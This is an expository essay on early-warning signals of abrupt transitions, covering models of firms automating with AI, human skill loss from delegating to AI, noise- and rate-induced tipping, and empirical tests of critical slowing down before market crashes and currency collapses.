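The recovery rate is constant because a firm with an opportunity switches completely, however small the gain. It would also be constant if firms considered only current profits, so foresight is not the reason. The incentive to rebuild a team weakens as x* rises, but the number of firms that act on it does not fall until the incentive disappears. This is an abrupt threshold rather than a smooth fold, so the general result that recovery slows near a fold does not apply. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, note that some systems with sudden shifts show no critical slowing down. In Banerjee and Wang's model, foresight lets firms leave the human-augmented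 state long before that state disappears.

The cascade itself is gradual. If it starts at x = 0.95, about four percentage points of firms automate in the first month, and x falls below 0.519 after some 15 months. Anyone watching adoption would see this, but by then the fall in x gives each remaining firm a stronger reason to automate.

### How wide is the range?

The argument's third premise requires several equilibria over a wide range of fundamentals, and these numbers support it only weakly. In the central case, both equilibria exist while AI could replace between 35.9 and 39.2 per cent of a team. That range shrinks to less than one percentage point if payroll affects demand less and full teams have a smaller profit advantage, and grows to about eight points if both effects are stronger. The cascade from a fully human-augmented state becomes possible at 37.5 per cent. If AI could replace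 one more percentage point of the team each year, that state would be exposed to a cascade for only about 20 months before it stopped being an equilibrium anyway.

Flexible wages narrow the range further. As firms automate, demand for workers falls and so do wages, which makes teams cheaper to rebuild. Lower wages also reduce spending, which partly offsets this. If a 10 per cent fall in employment lowers wages by about 1.6 per cent, the range shrinks from 3.3 percentage points to 1.2. The range also narrows if displaced workers quickly find other local jobs. If they recovered half their lost earnings at once, it would be about half as wide.

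Switching costs matter even more for the part that depends on expectations. Under Banerjee and Wang's formula and central values, a one-off cost of 5 per cent of annual payroll lowers the highest starting point for a cascade from 0.99 to 0.85. A cost of 17 per cent lowers it to the tipping share, x*, so pessimism alone can no longer cause a cascade from above that share. That cost is just over five months' pay for each worker replaced, and severance and installing new systems might well cost more.

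Banerjee and Wang present the numbers as an illustration. Census data on revenue and payroll in American professional services support their figure for the size of the market, but κ is an assumption loosely based on mark-ups across the economy. Their model also treats firms as identical, and differences among firms can smooth the switch. Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann argue in *Ruling Out Multiplicity and Indeterminacy* that such differences can also remove the extra equilibria in a version of Matsuyama's model.

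### Public shocks that leave one path

The models so far hold conditions constant while people choose. In *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings*, Frankel and Pauzner (2000) let conditions fluctuate and find that there is no longer a choice between paths.

They imagine workers who choose between cottage production and manufacturing, which uses more energy. Each worker gets occasional chances to switch. Suppose that once oil costs $1,000 a barrel, cottage production is better whatever others do. If the price were fixed at $999, an economy with everyone in manufacturing could stay that way forever. But if the price fluctuates, a worker choosing at $999 knows the price could easily pass $1,000 before the next chance to switch, and others would then leave manufacturing. So the worker chooses cottage production at $999. A worker choosing at $998 can predict this and does the same, and the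 same reasoning applies at successively lower prices.

A similar argument starts from very cheap oil and works upwards. In Frankel and Pauzner's illustration, workers always choose manufacturing when oil is below $10 and cottage production when it is above $50. Between those prices, they choose whichever sector is already large enough. Each combination of oil price and workforce division has only one outcome, so sunspots have no influence.

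This resembles the global games of currency attacks, except that everyone sees the same price and the uncertainty is about the future. The shocks can be as small as one likes, but they need three properties:

- They must be able, eventually, to make either choice best regardless of what others do.
- They must persist, so that today's value says something about tomorrow's.
- They must come often, so that conditions change before many people have moved.

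The argument still holds with occasional large jumps, as long as smaller changes continue between them. Frankel and Pauzner concede that it also requires people to agree on the details of the shocks and trust one another to carry out complicated calculations.

Their formula for very small shocks can be applied to Banerjee and Wang's fixed-wage model. With r = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, a fully human-augmented economy starts to automate when x* passes 0.524, the same value at which the self-fulfilling cascade first became possible. This is much as speculators attack a doomed currency as soon as an attack can work. A fully automated economy returns to human teams only when x* falls below 0.476. Between the two values, each economy stays as it is.

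*Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World* (Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner, 2001) finds that as the waiting time between opportunities to switch actions approaches zero, players ignore the current state and choose the risk-dominant action. In Banerjee and Wang's model, this is the action with the higher average payoff if every value of x from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Firms keep their teams if x* is below 0.5 and automate if it is above, so at x* = 0.519 automation is narrowly risk-dominant.

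A unique path does not restore slowing down, just as a single threshold for currency attacks does not. The economy still switches when x* is a little above one half, although the human-augmented state would survive until x* reached 1, and that state's recovery rate is still ρ. The distance between x* and the switching point would also be hard to measure. In the central case, the difference between 0.519 and 0.524 changes a firm's gain from keeping its team by less than 0.02 per cent of its payroll.

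### Stocks that still slow down

Forward-looking people can produce critical slowing down if they are changing something that takes time to build, and if they move more slowly when they have less to gain. Krugman's equations show this with one change. Suppose that each extra worker now lowers the return to working in an industry, so that the economy has a stable division of labour between the two. Let b be the strength of this effect near the equilibrium. After a small shock, the distance from equilibrium changes at the rate

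λ = [r − √(r² + 4γb)]/2.

As the equilibrium nears a fold, b and λ both approach zero. With r = 0.05 and γb = 0.05, λ is −0.20 and half of a shock fades in 3.5 years. When γb falls to 0.005, λ is −0.05 and the same recovery takes 14 years. Although these workers have perfect foresight, they adjust slowly because moving faster costs more and their incentive to move is too weak to justify the extra cost.

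The number of experienced claims handlers in the insurance example might behave like this, since companies need years to train them and cannot create them by changing their expectations. An analyst could then see staffing recover more slowly from shocks before a fold, even if insurers' share prices showed no slowing. But if the companies can already reach another equilibrium, they could abandon the old one while shocks to staffing still fade in the usual 3.5 years.

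## Expectation-driven switches compared with noise-induced and rate-induced tipping

If an industry changes abruptly while it still recovers normally from small shocks, changed expectations are only one possible cause. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways in which the climate could tip. It could pass a bifurcation such as a fold, random shocks could knock it out of its present state, or conditions could change too fast for it to keep up. Societies can also tip in a fourth way that the climate cannot, because people's expectations change.

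### Random shocks

In noise-induced tipping, random shocks push a system across the boundary between two stable states. The system is like a ball in a valley, where the floor is the stable equilibrium and the top of the nearest ridge is the unstable one. The height of the ridge above the floor is called the barrier.

A small equation shows how the barrier relates to the fold:

dx/dt = x² − m.

The stable equilibrium is at −√m and the unstable one at √m, and they meet in a fold when m falls to zero. The recovery rate is 2√m and the barrier is (4/3)m^1.5. For m = 1, Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, give the average wait before shocks push the system over the ridge:

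T = π·exp(4/(3D)),

where D is half the variance that the shocks add per unit of time. At D = 0.4 the average wait is about 88 units of time. At D = 0.2 it is about 2,500, and at D = 0.1 it is 1.9 million.

This is a case of Kramers' law, which scientists first used for chemical reactions. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, explains it by dividing time into equal stretches and treating each as an attempt to escape. To succeed, the system needs a run of shocks that push it uphill faster than it slides back. If it has a 1 in 100 chance of climbing a certain height in one attempt, it has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of climbing twice as high, because it must be lucky twice. The average number of attempts needed to escape therefore grows exponentially with the height of the barrier.

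Failed attempts to escape do not affect later ones, so a long calm does not make an escape more likely. An escape can also come early, since about one in ten happens within the first tenth of the average wait.

The recovery rate in this example is 2 throughout, so the jump comes far from the fold and autocorrelation stays flat. Variance also stays flat unless the shocks grow, and growing shocks are one explanation of stock market crashes.

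Slowing down is still some guide to the risk. Here the barrier is proportional to the cube of the recovery rate, so when recovery takes twice as long, the barrier falls to an eighth. At D = 0.1, this cuts the average wait before a jump from 1.9 million time units to a few dozen. A system that drifts towards a fold will therefore usually jump before it gets there.

Researchers often disagree about what caused a shift. Boettiger and colleagues describe a study of 25 abrupt climate changes during the last ice age that found no slowing down and attributed the changes to chance, though a later study disagreed. Studying only records that end in a shift also creates a bias, because researchers may find a warning where none existed. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) reports that simulated systems that tip purely by chance produce more false positives than usual.

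### Change that is too fast

In rate-induced tipping, conditions change faster than the system can follow. Ashwin and colleagues' simplest example is

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1,

where λ stands for outside conditions and rises at a constant speed r. If λ stood still, there would be a stable equilibrium at −λ − 1 and an unstable one at −λ + 1. They are always 2 apart, and the recovery rate is always 2. A rise in λ moves both downwards without bringing them closer together.

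To see whether x keeps up, let y = x + λ. Then

dy/dt = y² − 1 + r.

For r below 1, y settles at −√(1 − r), so x follows the moving equilibrium at a fixed distance. At r = 0.75 that distance is 0.5. At r = 1 the stable point for y merges with the unstable one. Above 1, y always rises, so x falls ever further behind the moving equilibrium, even though a stable equilibrium exists at every moment.

Relative to the moving equilibrium, this is a fold in which r is the changing condition. Deviations from x's path fade at the rate 2√(1 − r), so recovery would slow down if r rose gradually towards 1. If r jumped from 0.2 to 1.5, there would be no time to observe the slowing.

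Ritchie and Sieber let λ rise from 0 to 3 and stop, changing fastest in the middle. Without shocks, x keeps up as long as the peak speed is below 3, which is three times the limit for steady change because the fast stretch is short. They then set the peak speed at 2.8 and added weak shocks. Autocorrelation had barely begun to rise when λ was moving fastest, and variance rose later still. Escapes were most frequent 1.5 time units after λ's speed peaked, when λ had finished more than 99 per cent of its rise. The statistics rose before most escapes, but too late for anyone to prevent them by slowing λ down.

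An industry might be vulnerable in the same way. It might retrain its staff successfully if AI took over 2 per cent of their tasks each year but fail if it took over 10 per cent a year, even if AI ended up with the same total share of tasks in both cases.

### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Autocorrelation | Variance | Fundamentals | Response to news that leaves fundamentals unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
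| Passing a fold | Rises towards 1 | Rises | Drift slowly to a threshold | A small deviation that fades, slowly if the fold is near |
| Random shocks | Flat | Flat, or rises if shocks grow | Need not change | A small deviation that fades, unless it crosses the boundary |
| Change that is too fast | Rises late or not at all | Rises late or not at all | Change quickly | A small deviation that fades |
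| Changed expectations | Flat | Flat | Need not change, if they allow several equilibria | Possibly the whole switch |

The rows describe pure cases, and real shifts can combine them. Changed expectations also work differently in global-game models of currency attacks, where fundamentals do have a threshold.

Autocorrelation and variance cannot separate random shocks from changed expectations, since both measures can be flat in either case. Researchers could in principle separate them using the last column of the table. For example, if a hoax about a large insurer's plans were exposed within a day, researchers would learn something about how other insurers respond to expectations alone. But such events are rare, and nobody can stage one for a whole economy.

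### Is a rumour noise?

In the earlier bank run example, 20 of 100 depositors normally withdraw early, and the others run if they expect more than 57 withdrawals. Suppose a false rumour that the bank is in trouble spreads, and everyone runs.

Rumours can reasonably be called noise, because nobody can predict when one will start or how convincing it will be. Most rumours fade, as most shocks do. If one in 500 is convincing enough to start a run, runs will come at random after a long average wait, much as Kramers' law predicts. Economists also define a sunspot as a random event.

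The argument against treating this as noise-induced tipping is that a rumour does not itself change the number of withdrawals. In noise-induced tipping, shocks push the system over the ridge, and its ordinary dynamics then carry it to the other state. Here the number of withdrawals is still 20 when the other depositors decide to run, but their response to that number has changed. Suppose the number of early withdrawals normally varies with a standard deviation of 3. The threshold of 57 is then about 12 standard deviations above the average, and an analyst who judged the risk from past fluctuations would conclude that a run was practically impossible. Unlike a ball in a valley, depositors also know that rumours happen and may keep less money in the bank because of it.

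Whether the run is noise-induced or an expectation-driven switch depends on what counts as the state of the system. If the state includes the number of withdrawals that depositors expect, the rumour is a shock that raises this number from 20 to more than 57, and the run is noise-induced. If the state includes only actual withdrawals, the run is an expectation-driven switch. Early-warning statistics usually come from records of what people did, so the second description is more useful here.

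### A model of lost skill

Park and colleagues model delegation to AI and find that human skill can collapse abruptly. They propose slowing down as a warning of that collapse. In the first of the model's two equations, people gain skill by doing tasks themselves, more slowly as they near mastery, and lose it in proportion to the share of tasks they delegate. In the second, people delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are and less when it is less capable, and they delegate more readily if others do.

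Skill and AI capability (K) both range from 0 to 1. While K is below 1, full skill with no delegation and complete dependence with no skill are both stable. The full-skill state becomes unstable only when K reaches 1.

Yet in simulations of 100 people, skill collapses much earlier. Average skill stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80, then falls to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90, with the steepest fall near K = 0.85. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to noise, which pushes people across the boundary before the stable state disappears.

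Noise is probably only part of the explanation. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks. With the paper's baseline values and no noise, the two equations lead from that starting point back to full skill at K = 0.70 but to dependence at K = 0.80. Some of the simulated collapses therefore begin on the side of the boundary that leads to dependence, where there is no stable state to recover to.

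How much warning would the model give to a population that did start near full skill? Its equations imply these values for small deviations:

| AI capability K | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate of delegation, per step | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| Autocorrelation of delegation | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Recovery rate of skill, per step | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

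Delegation does slow down, and its variance nearly triples between K = 0.50 and K = 0.85. But Park and colleagues suggest tracking skill, whose recovery rate does not depend on K. With the noise used in the simulations, the larger fluctuations in delegation would raise the variance of skill by only about 2 per cent. Boettiger and colleagues describe a similar problem in a model of an animal population, where the signal appeared only among juveniles, and only if the shocks affected juveniles alone.

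Even an analyst who monitored delegation could misjudge the timing. Delegation's recovery rate falls linearly to zero at K = 1, so extrapolation would predict a collapse well past the simulated threshold of about 0.85. Capability would also have to rise slowly enough for a trend to emerge. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI scores on professional tests by those of human experts, which gives 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4. On that measure, AI went from well below the simulated threshold to just above it in one generation of models.

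The people in this model also respond only to AI's current abilities and to how much others delegate. If they acted on what they expected of next year's AI, they could begin to delegate while K was low and recovery was still fast. Park and colleagues acknowledge that existing data support their estimates of how quickly people lose skills, but do not yet show that there is a threshold.

In the model at K = 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises average skill from 0.16 to 0.31. Random AI failures help for the same reason, so some shocks push people away from dependence.

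### Every signal and no tipping point

Slowing down can also be a false alarm, because it can occur when no fold is near. Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024) show in *Illusions of Criticality* that a stable system can produce all the usual signals if its parts influence one another unequally. They call such an episode a pseudo-bifurcation.

Their simplest model has two parts, which could stand for a few large insurers and many small ones. Let n be the large insurers' deviation from their usual share of delegated claims and r that of the small ones. Leaving out random shocks,

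dn/dt = −αn + r/κ,

dr/dt = κn − αr.

Deviations fade at the rate α, and κ measures how one-sided the influence is. The two groups affect each other equally when κ is 1, but when κ is 10, the large insurers affect the small ones a hundred times as strongly as the small ones affect them.

In the long run, deviations fade at the rate α − 1, regardless of κ. With α = 2 that rate is 1, so raising κ brings the system no closer to a bifurcation. But at κ = 10, a deviation of 1 among the large insurers grows to nearly 2 among the small ones before it fades. When shocks of constant strength hit both groups, raising κ from 1 to 5 makes the variance of r four times as large, and raising it from 1 to 10 makes it thirteen times as large. The time over which r stays correlated with its recent past grows in the same proportion.

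An analyst could easily mistake this for the approach to a fold. When Troude and colleagues simulated a system with rising κ alongside systems approaching real bifurcations, the statistics followed very similar paths. They also found signs of the mechanism in recordings of brain activity during epileptic seizures. One way to tell the difference is to check which part moves first, because in a pseudo-bifurcation the influential part deviates before the rest. This test is not always conclusive, since systems with several parts also tend to pass through such a phase before a real bifurcation.

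### Cascades that shorten the warning

Even when a real fold is approaching, a warning may come too late if one system tips another. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast whether a system would tip within a fixed period. They extrapolated the square of the recovery rate, which falls linearly near a fold if conditions change at a constant speed.

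For a single system moving steadily towards a fold, the forecasts were good shortly before the event but quickly got worse as the lead time increased. If conditions came close to the fold and then turned back, extrapolation could raise a false alarm.

They then let a slow system drive another that was 20 times as fast. When the slow system affected the fast one only during the slow system's own tipping, forecasts for the fast system were no better than chance until that tipping began, because the fast system's recovery rate had no earlier trend to extrapolate. Suppose the training of claims handlers collapsed over five years, and this caused insurers to rewrite their contracts within three months. Data on the contracts could then give at most a few years' notice, even if AI had been improving steadily for decades.

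## What early-warning statistics showed before market crashes and currency collapses

Financial markets are a natural place to look for slowing down because they crash fairly often, have data for every trading day, and are full of people trying to guess what others will do next. Several research teams have looked for slowing down before crashes, and most found little or none. Traders' foresight is only one of several possible explanations for this.

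### How a test works

For a stock market, analysts usually apply the moving-window method described earlier to an index's daily closing prices in the months or years before a crash. Daily returns wouldn't work because their autocorrelation is always close to zero. Analysts first subtract the trend, a weighted average of prices in which nearby days count most. They then calculate autocorrelation and variance for each window, which might cover days 1 to 100, then days 2 to 101, and so on.

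Kendall's τ measures how consistently these readings rise. It compares every pair of readings:

τ = (C − D)/(C + D),

where C is the number of pairs in which the later reading is higher and D the number in which it is lower. For the readings 0.70, 0.72, 0.71, 0.75 and 0.80, nine pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 0.8. A series that always rises has a τ of 1, and one that always falls has a τ of −1.

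It is harder to tell whether a given τ could have arisen by chance. Neighbouring windows share 99 of their 100 days, so the readings drift up or down for long stretches even when nothing has changed. A standard significance test treats the readings as independent, so it finds trends almost everywhere. Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018) applied such a test to autocorrelation before four crises in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* All twelve trends were highly significant, and nine of them were falling.

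They therefore made 1,000 artificial price series by drawing real daily returns at random and chaining them together, then put each series through the whole procedure. The corrected p-value is the share of artificial series with a τ at least as high as that of the real series.

### Stock market crashes

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, examined the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They also examined the S&P 500 and NASDAQ before the last three crashes, and the main German and British indices before the last two. For each crash, they used 1,000 trading days of data ending at the market's peak, at least a month before prices collapsed. Autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none before every crash, and this held across more than a million combinations of settings.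 Variance rose strongly, with weaker statistical support for the S&P 500 and NASDAQ than for the Dow.

They then searched 115 years of Dow data for every period in which variance had risen this strongly, with a τ above 0.9, and found sixteen. Five came before the four big crashes and four before smaller crises, such as the panic of 1907 and the oil shock of 1973. The other seven were false alarms, five of them between 1945 and 1970.

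Even the successful signals would have been hard to use. One of the two signals counted as warnings of the 1929 crash ended in May 1927, more than two years before the crash. The signal before the 2000 crash began in December 1995, so an investor who sold at once would have missed four years of rising prices. The 1973 signal began only eight weeks before the oil shock.

The way Guttal and colleagues measured variance may also explain part of its rise. If a market doubles while its percentage fluctuations stay the same, its variance in index points quadruples. Diks and colleagues took logarithms of prices to avoid this problem, but Guttal and colleagues don't mention doing this. When they looked at percentage returns instead, variance did not rise consistently before the 1987 crash on the NASDAQ or the 2000 crash on the Dow and the S&P 500.

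Guttal and colleagues conclude that growing random shocks caused the crashes. Larger shocks raise variance without changing autocorrelation, which matches what they found. In their simulations, growing shocks also pushed a system into its other state while it was still far from a fold. But the forward-looking firms described earlier produced the same pattern without growing shocks. These two explanations cannot be distinguished from index prices alone, and Guttal and colleagues leave open whether the larger shocks came from outside the market or from the traders.

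Diks and colleagues looked at shorter periods, 200 and 500 trading days before each crisis. For the 2008 crisis they added two measures of market stress. The TED spread is the gap between the interest rates that banks and the American government pay on three-month loans, and the VIX tracks how much investors expect share prices to fluctuate. Their results for autocorrelation were:

| Crisis and series | τ, 200 days | Corrected p | τ, 500 days | Corrected p |
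|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday 1987, S&P 500 | 0.78 | 0.045 | −0.57 | 0.84 |
| Asian crisis 1997, Hang Seng | −0.29 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Dot-com crash 2000, NASDAQ | −0.67 | 0.90 | −0.56 | 0.83 |
| 2008 crisis, S&P 500 | −0.64 | 0.87 | −0.56 | 0.83 |
| 2008 crisis, TED spread | 0.49 | 0.19 | −0.38 | 0.70 |
| 2008 crisis, VIX | −0.60 | 0.87 | −0.51 | 0.83 |

Only Black Monday shows a significant rise. The rise persisted when Diks and colleagues changed the smoothing and the window length, but over 500 days the trend was downward. One significant result in twelve is also weak evidence, since twelve independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive 46 per cent of the time.

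Diks and colleagues' results for variance did not strongly confirm those of Guttal and colleagues. None of the twelve variance trends was significant at the 5 per cent level. The closest to significance was the trend for the S&P 500 over the 500 days before the 2008 crisis, with a p-value of 0.052, and the index's variance fell over the last 200 of those days. Diks and colleagues see no contradiction, because the two studies used different crises, windows and simulations.

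Gatfaoui, Nagot and de Peretti (2016), in *Are critical slowing down indicators useful to detect financial crises?*, compared eleven stock markets before the crisis that began in 2007 and found that autocorrelation gave a useful warning only in Portugal. In some countries it rose in late 2005, well before a brief market fall in May 2006, but then gave no warning of the much larger crisis. Variance rose in eight of the eleven markets but not in the United States, where the crisis started. Those eight rises appeared only in cumulative returns, not in the logarithms of the indices.

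These studies mostly start from known crashes, so they provide little evidence of how often an indicator misleads on ordinary days. Bertschinger and Pfante (2020), in *Early Warning Signs of Financial Market Turmoils*, scored indicators on every trading day from 1950 to 2016. Their score is the chance that an indicator is higher on a random day before turmoil than on a random other day, so guessing scores 0.5. They built each indicator to suit a particular simulated market, and most worked almost perfectly there. On the real S&P 500, an indicator based on the growth in variance expected near a tipping point scored 0.67 one day ahead and 0.53 four weeks ahead. Recent volatility scored higher, at 0.70 and 0.67. Only the one-day results were clearly better than guessing.

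### Crypto crashes with and without a build-up

Crypto markets offer more crashes to study and much finer data. Many traders there use perpetual futures, contracts with no end date that let them bet on a coin's price with borrowed money. If the price moves too far against a trader, the exchange closes the position automatically. When the price is falling, these forced sales push it down further and trigger more sales. On 10 October 2025, exchanges closed about $19 billion of positions this way within a few hours.

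Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, studied that crash and six earlier ones in bitcoin futures. He tried 39 combinations of smoothing and window length so that the results would not depend on one lucky choice. The table gives the share of combinations in which autocorrelation rose significantly before each crash, for the price and for open interest (the total value of outstanding contracts).

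| Crash | Price | Open interest |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 67% | 38% |
| November 2022 | 67% | 54% |
| August 2024 | 72% | 8% |
| December 2024 | 79% | 26% |
| February 2025 | 3% | 10% |
| April 2025 | 85% | 21% |
| October 2025 | 10% | 59% |

Evidence from October 2025 suggests that the warning lies in traders' borrowing and not in the price, while evidence from August 2024 suggests the reverse.

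The price gave no signal in February and October 2025, when unexpected news about tariffs set off the crashes. Garcia Seuma suggests that the other five crashes built up over hours or days, which left time for slowing down to develop. He formed this idea after seeing the results and describes it as a hypothesis to test on future crashes. The five positive results may also be weaker than they look, because the significance test does not account for the overlap between windows and can easily count a chance drift in either direction as a trend. If each crash had a 50 per cent chance of showing a rise, five or more of the seven would show one 23 per cent of the time.

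Garcia Seuma also compared changes in the balance between aggressive buying and selling with those at 300 ordinary moments in the market. The balance became less variable before all six crashes with data, and before four of them the drop in variability was larger than in 95 per cent of the ordinary moments. Slowing down would normally make the balance more variable. Rising price variance was too common to be informative, which casts doubt on the warning sign used in *Critical slowing down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse*, a jump in the standard deviation of crypto prices.

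### Floating and fixed currencies

The clearest positive results come from exchange rates recorded every few seconds. In *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018) studied the Australian dollar and the Swiss franc against the Japanese yen, looking for moments when autocorrelation, variance and the strength of slow fluctuations all rose together to unusually high levels. These signals appeared for up to three days before the Australian dollar's sharpest fall, on 6 October 2008.

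The signals became unreliable once observations were more than about two minutes apart, which could explain why studies of daily prices find so little. Suppose half of a shock to an exchange rate normally fades in ten minutes. Even if recovery became ten times slower, less than a ten-thousandth of the shock would remain after a day, so daily data would not show the slowing.

Large moves were 1.7 to 11.9 times as likely after a signal as at other times, depending on the currency and the indicator. The lowest figure was for autocorrelation in the franc, where fewer than one signal in ten preceded a large move. Wen and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on the same data they used to calculate these figures, so a trader who used them later would probably do worse. They counted the biggest 5 per cent of moves as large, and most of these were far smaller than a currency collapse.

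Both of these currencies floated freely. A fixed exchange rate cannot show slowing down in the same way, because the central bank decides how quickly the rate recovers. When traders push the rate down, the bank uses its foreign reserves to buy its own currency until the rate returns to the peg. It can do this just as quickly with a month of reserves left as with ten years' worth, so the rate looks equally stable until the bank abandons the peg.

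Other data could in principle reveal more. In Krugman's example, the level of the central bank's reserves was a warning even though their fluctuations were not. Interest rates might also give warning. If investors see a 5 per cent chance each month of a 10 per cent devaluation, they will want about half a percentage point of extra interest a month to hold the currency. An analyst could measure whether this extra interest takes longer to return to normal after each scare as the collapse approaches. None of these studies ran that test on a fixed exchange rate that later collapsed. For the Asian crisis, which began when Thailand gave up its fixed rate in July 1997, Diks and colleagues used share prices in Hong Kong, whose fixed rate survived.

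Economists have more often tried to predict currency crises from fundamentals. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, tracked monthly figures such as reserves and exports. When one of these crosses a threshold based on past crises, it signals a crisis within the next two years. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, tested this model and two others on the Asian crisis. The first was somewhat informative but not reliable, and the other two were not useful. Diks and colleagues note that later statistical models also gave only limited warning of the 2008 crisis.

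### Would traders erase the signal?

William Brock, an economist who co-wrote the 2009 review with Scheffer and colleagues, doubted that slowing down would ever predict stock market crashes. In a talk reported by the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, he argued that traders would act on any such signal and so make it disappear. The review makes a similar point, that predictable patterns in financial markets disappear quickly because people can profit from them.

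Slow recovery is a predictable pattern, so traders can profit from it. Suppose a shock pushes a share index 2 per cent below its usual level, and half of the gap normally closes in ten trading days. Anyone who buys after the shock can expect to gain 1 per cent in two weeks, on top of the usual return. If trading costs a tenth of a per cent, many people will buy at once, and their buying closes most of the gap that same day. They only have to notice that prices tend to recover after a fall, even if they have never heard of critical slowing down.

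Traders could also use a rise in autocorrelation as a warning. If it reliably came a month before a crash, they would sell as soon as they saw it, and prices would fall then instead of a month later. As with currency attacks, some would try to sell even earlier to get out before the others.

The two versions of the argument differ about past crashes. If traders removed slow recovery simply by buying cheap shares, it should have been missing all along. If they had to learn about the warning first, it should have worked until researchers publicised it. The second version therefore predicts slowing down before Black Monday, which came long before anyone applied these statistics to markets. Guttal and colleagues found none before that crash or the one in 1929, but a handful of crashes is too few to decide between the two versions.

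Brock expected some exceptions, but only brief ones. The currency signals, which lasted three days at most before the largest fall, are consistent with that. Trading may also remove a variance signal less easily than a slow-recovery signal, because knowing that prices will swing more does not tell a trader whether to buy or sell. But options let traders bet on the size of the swings, so trading can still weaken the variance signal somewhat.

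The argument applies only where people can trade quickly and cheaply. If insurers took longer after each shock to return to the share of claims they usually delegate, no trader could make money by speeding up that return. The lack of slowing down in share prices is therefore weak evidence about how an industry would behave before it switched to AI.

### Other reasons for finding nothing

Trading is not the only possible explanation, and some of the others have nothing to do with expectations.

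There are few independent cases, because the five indices that Guttal and colleagues studied fell in the same four crashes. The tests are also weak. In the 200 days before Black Monday, a Kendall's τ of 0.78 was only just significant, so a real but less steady rise would have looked like chance. Bertschinger and Pfante cite earlier work showing that tests based on Kendall's τ often miss genuine transitions.

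Share prices may be the wrong thing to measure. Economists often describe them as a random walk, in which each day's change is independent of the last and prices have no fixed level to return to. Smoothing makes it look as if they do. A pure random walk has an autocorrelation of about 0.8 after smoothing with the ten-day setting that Diks and colleagues used, and about 0.9 with a twenty-day setting. Much of the measured autocorrelation may therefore come from the analyst's choice of smoothing rather than from how the market recovers.

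A warning might instead appear in how different prices move together. Diks and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Quax, Kandhai and Sloot of interest-rate swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange fixed for variable interest payments. The swap rates themselves showed no slowing down before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, but a measure of how information spreads between them changed beforehand. *Identifying early-warning signals of critical transitions with strong noise* reports a warning from a different measure of the same swap data. Both results concern a single bankruptcy, so they provide little evidence of how often such measures would raise false alarms.

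Diks and colleagues give expectations as one reason they found so little warning. Traders learn, respond to news and may bring a crisis forward because they fear it. But no study described here measured what traders expected, so none can show that foresight kept autocorrelation flat. Larger shocks, infrequent data or a weak test could each have produced the same result.

A better test would compare markets in which people differ in how far they look ahead or how quickly they can act. Housing offers a rough comparison, because homes take months to sell and buyers cannot easily bet on a fall in prices. According to Diks and colleagues, Tan and Cheong (2014) found strong signs of slowing down in American house prices around the subprime mortgage crisis, and weaker signs around the Asian and dot-com crises. This is consistent with fast trading hiding the signal in share prices. But Guttal and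 colleagues question whether the housing result would hold under different settings, and slow sales could make house prices sluggish even if every buyer had perfect foresight.

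## How mixed and limited foresight can restore the signal

Home buyers differ from one another, and few plan as carefully as the firms in an economist's model. The same is true of most organisations that might hand work to AI. This is the best reply to the argument against relying on slowing down as a warning, because in most models where recovery does not slow before a transition, the actors are all alike or look far ahead.

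### Firms with different costs

In Banerjee and Wang's model the firms are identical, so they all become indifferent between people and automation at the same moment. Suppose instead that a full team costs some firms more than others, and that firms respond only to present conditions. Let x again be the share of firms that keep their teams, and let G(x) be the gain from keeping one, before subtracting a cost that varies from firm to firm. G rises with x because payrolls support local demand. If F(c) is the share of firms whose cost is below c, then F(G(x)) is the share that would choose a team today. Firms get chances to reorganise at the rate ρ, so

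dx/dt = ρ(F(G(x)) − x).

In equilibrium, F(G(x)) equals x. After a small shock, the distance from equilibrium shrinks at the rate

ρ(1 − fG′),

where f is the density of firms near indifference and G′ is the rate at which the gain rises with x. Together, fG′ measures how strongly firms respond to one another. Suppose a shock makes ten firms in a hundred drop their teams. If fG′ is 0.2, the fall in demand means that two fewer firms want a team, and the pull back towards the old share is four fifths as strong as it would be if firms ignored each other. If fG′ is 0.9, nine fewer want one, and only a tenth of the pull is left. At fG′ = 1 there is none, and the equilibrium disappears in a fold.

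With ρ = 0.5, as before, the approach to the fold looks like this:

| fG′ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate, per year | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Years until about 63% of a shock has faded | 2.5 | 4 | 20 |
| Autocorrelation of yearly observations | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

So the signal returns. Identical firms gave none because f was zero until the threshold, where every firm became indifferent at once.

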